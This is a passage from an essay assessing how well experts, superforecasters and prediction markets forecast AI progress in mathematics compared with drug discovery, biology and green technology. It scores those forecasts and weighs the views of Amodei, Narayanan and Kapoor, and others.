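The superforecaster in that interview, Dan Mayland, had read the rules and gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The median expert's 10% for 2027 suggests that many of the others were forecasting the mathematics and paid little attention to the waiting period. We can compare the forecasts with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. If the 2030 question resolves as yes, the panel's 20% would score 0.64, Mayland's 40% would score 0.36, and a forecast of 50% would score 0.25.

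Other groups did worse. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a 2024 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that the respondents' median date for AI solving something like a Millennium problem was about 2054. In mid-2026, the median on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was still December 2035, but only 17 people had answered, and the question requires that the AI work independently and that the solution be published in a peer-reviewed journal. A simpler question on the same site, isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020), stood at 38% in November 2025 with 230 forecasters, which was a reasonable forecast.

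A few people's forecasts were close. Terence Tao predicted in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that within a few years AI would sweep through the literature and suddenly solve thousands of conjectures, a few of them famous. AI has solved hundreds so far, and it solved the famous ones sooner than most people expected. Todd says Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, made a similar forecast in July 2025. Todd himself had put the chance of a Millennium Prize problem being solved by the end of 2027 at only 7%.

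The panel also underestimated progress on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard problems with known answers. Murphy and colleagues report a median forecast of 75% by 2030, but Todd puts the best score at 94% by September 2026.

The drug forecasts could be slightly too high in the short run. The panel counts drugs that companies discovered with AI methods available after 2022. A strict reading would exclude zasocitinib and rentosertib, because chemists designed both with earlier tools. For the 2027 figure to reach 1.6%, some other drug would have to get from discovery to substantial American sales in about four years. For 2040, the superforecasters' median was 45%, higher than the experts'. They may be right, because by then companies will be using AI to discover almost every new drug.

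### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei forecasts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in the 5 to 10 years after the arrival of what he calls powerful AI. In October 2024 he thought it could arrive as early as 2026. He described an AI that could prove unsolved theorems, which AI now does, and direct experiments with the skill of a top biologist, which nobody has shown AI can do. Even if powerful AI arrived this year, the forecast period would end in 2031 at the earliest.

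Forecasters have since estimated some of the same benefits. In June and July 2026 the expert panel answered questions about health under slow and rapid AI progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the medians:

| | 2023 | With slow AI progress | With rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria | 2.5 million | 1.65 million in 2050 | 500,000 in 2050 |
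| US life expectancy | 79 | 85 in 2100 | 95 in 2100 |

Amodei suggested that a compressed century of biology might double the human lifespan to about 150. The panel expected nothing close to that within 74 years, even if AI progressed rapidly. Many panelists thought poverty and weak health systems would limit the fall in deaths from infectious disease, whatever drugs AI discovers. That seems right for malaria and tuberculosis, which already have effective treatments.

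Drug companies' forecasts are also modest. Vas Narasimhan, who runs Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, expects that within a decade AI could cut the average development time from 12 years to eight. He also hopes AI will raise the approval rate for drugs entering trials from 8% to 12%. AI-derived drugs would slightly exceed 12% just by keeping their high success rate in Phase 1, so reaching that figure requires no breakthrough in biology.

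Hassabis has suggested that AI could help solve all diseases within a decade, but his own company has had trouble meeting a much nearer target. In January 2026 he expected Isomorphic Labs, the drug company he leads, to start its first human trials by the end of the year. In late November the company was still preparing for them, according to the Hindustan Times article. A delay of some months matters little for a drug that may take ten years to develop, and it doesn't show that the molecules are bad.

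In February, *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) predicted that Phase 3 results would provide the definitive test of AI-designed drugs during 2026. They didn't, because zasocitinib came more from physics calculations than from AI, and rentosertib's Phase 3 trial has barely begun.

The most optimistic forecast of the autumn, *A golden age of science is coming*, published in October on the blog Noahpinion, has no numbers to check. It argues that science has always been short of talented people, and that AI removes this limit because companies can run as many artificial researchers as their computers allow. The argument is strong for fields at the top of the ranking. In fields near the bottom, extra researchers would mostly have to wait for the same patients and telescopes, unless they found ways to need fewer tests.

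### Could AI slow science down?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton expect much slower change. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argued that a new technology takes decades to transform an economy, because organisations have to change how they work and rightly move slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Three months later, in *Could AI slow science?*, they argued that AI might even hold science back.

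Narayanan and Kapoor start from what they call the production–progress paradox. Scientists published about 500 times as many papers in 2015 as in 1900, but by most available measures progress has stayed constant or slowed. For example, when researchers compared Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s, they rated the later ones about as highly as the earlier ones. Narayanan and Kapoor think the growth in papers may be part of the cause, since scientists can read only so many and tend to fall back on work that is already famous. If so, using AI to write more papers would do little to speed up progress, because a shortage of papers isn't what limits it.

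They also expect more errors. They had found that mistakes in machine learning affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields, and they doubt that most scientists can write or check software well enough to catch such mistakes.

*Could AI slow science?* has since proved partly right. Physicists are posting papers faster than their colleagues can read them, and mathematicians have a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis that they are only beginning to understand. But a solved problem is a much better sign of progress than a published paper, and AI has now solved many problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. The paper also dealt with AI much like the models of mid-2025, whereas Amodei was writing about far stronger systems, so both could be right about the systems they discussed.

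Todd notes that AI has not yet had large effects on growth or employment. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that change comes slowly, but Todd and most other forecasters expected it too, so it does little to support their view over anyone else's.

In 2025, State of AI, a yearly report on the industry, predicted that an AI agent would make a scientific discovery from start to finish, including choosing a worthwhile question. By mid-2026, the report had found no clear case of this. OpenAI's October results in mathematics came closer, but people had posed the problems.

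### Did forecasters err more in fields without experiments?

The best comparison comes from a 2022 tournament in which the same people forecast both AI and physical technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions. On four tests of AI, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups underestimated progress on these tests but overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen cost more than they expected, and far less carbon was captured.

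The table adds some other cases:

| Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics** | | |
| AI reaches gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025: 2.3% (superforecasters) and 8.6% (experts), in 2022 | July 2025 | Too slow |
| AI solves something like a Millennium problem in about 2054, in 2024 | September 2026 | Too slow |
| 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, in 2025 | 94% by September 2026 | Too slow |
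| **Physical technology and medicine** | | |
| Fusion ignition by 2012 | December 2022 | Too fast |
| Hydrogen from renewable electricity at $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, in 2022 | $7.50 | Too fast |
| 320,000 to 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024, in 2022 | 10,000 tonnes | Too fast |
| Isomorphic's first human trial by the end of 2026, in January 2026 | Not begun in late November | Probably too fast |

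If the direction of each error were an independent coin flip, the chance of all seven falling this way would be one in 128. But the three errors about mathematics have much the same cause, and the two about green technology may also share one. Counting each of these groups once leaves four cases and raises the chance to one in 16. The cases were also hand-picked, and anyone who chooses cases after the event can find patterns that aren't there.

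Timing also biases the sample. By December 2026, a forecast of 2054 could only have turned out too slow, because nobody will know until 2054 whether it was too early. Hassabis's deadline is the end of this year, so his forecast can only turn out right or too fast. The tournament's forecasts of hydrogen prices and carbon capture avoid this bias because they were for a fixed year. They are still weak evidence about experiments, because the price of hydrogen depends heavily on factories, electricity prices and subsidies.

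Forecasters have also done well on mathematics over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was about right. Todd's account of his own mistakes suggests why longer forecasts go wrong. Suppose a score doubles every six months, starting with a rise from 2% to 4%. After two and a half years it reaches 64%, but someone who expects another two points every six months would predict 12%. Extrapolating in a straight line does less harm with drug trials, which don't speed up like that, but it would have badly misled anyone forecasting the cost of genome sequencing.

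The evidence therefore suggests that the two kinds of field differ, but doesn't establish it. A forecaster also has to decide whether the surprise in mathematics is a reason to expect faster progress in biology. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming. Even if it does, new drugs will still need trials. The panel's forecasts of drug sales in 2030 will be a fairer test than anything in the table, because they give numbers for a fixed year and depend on trials in patients.
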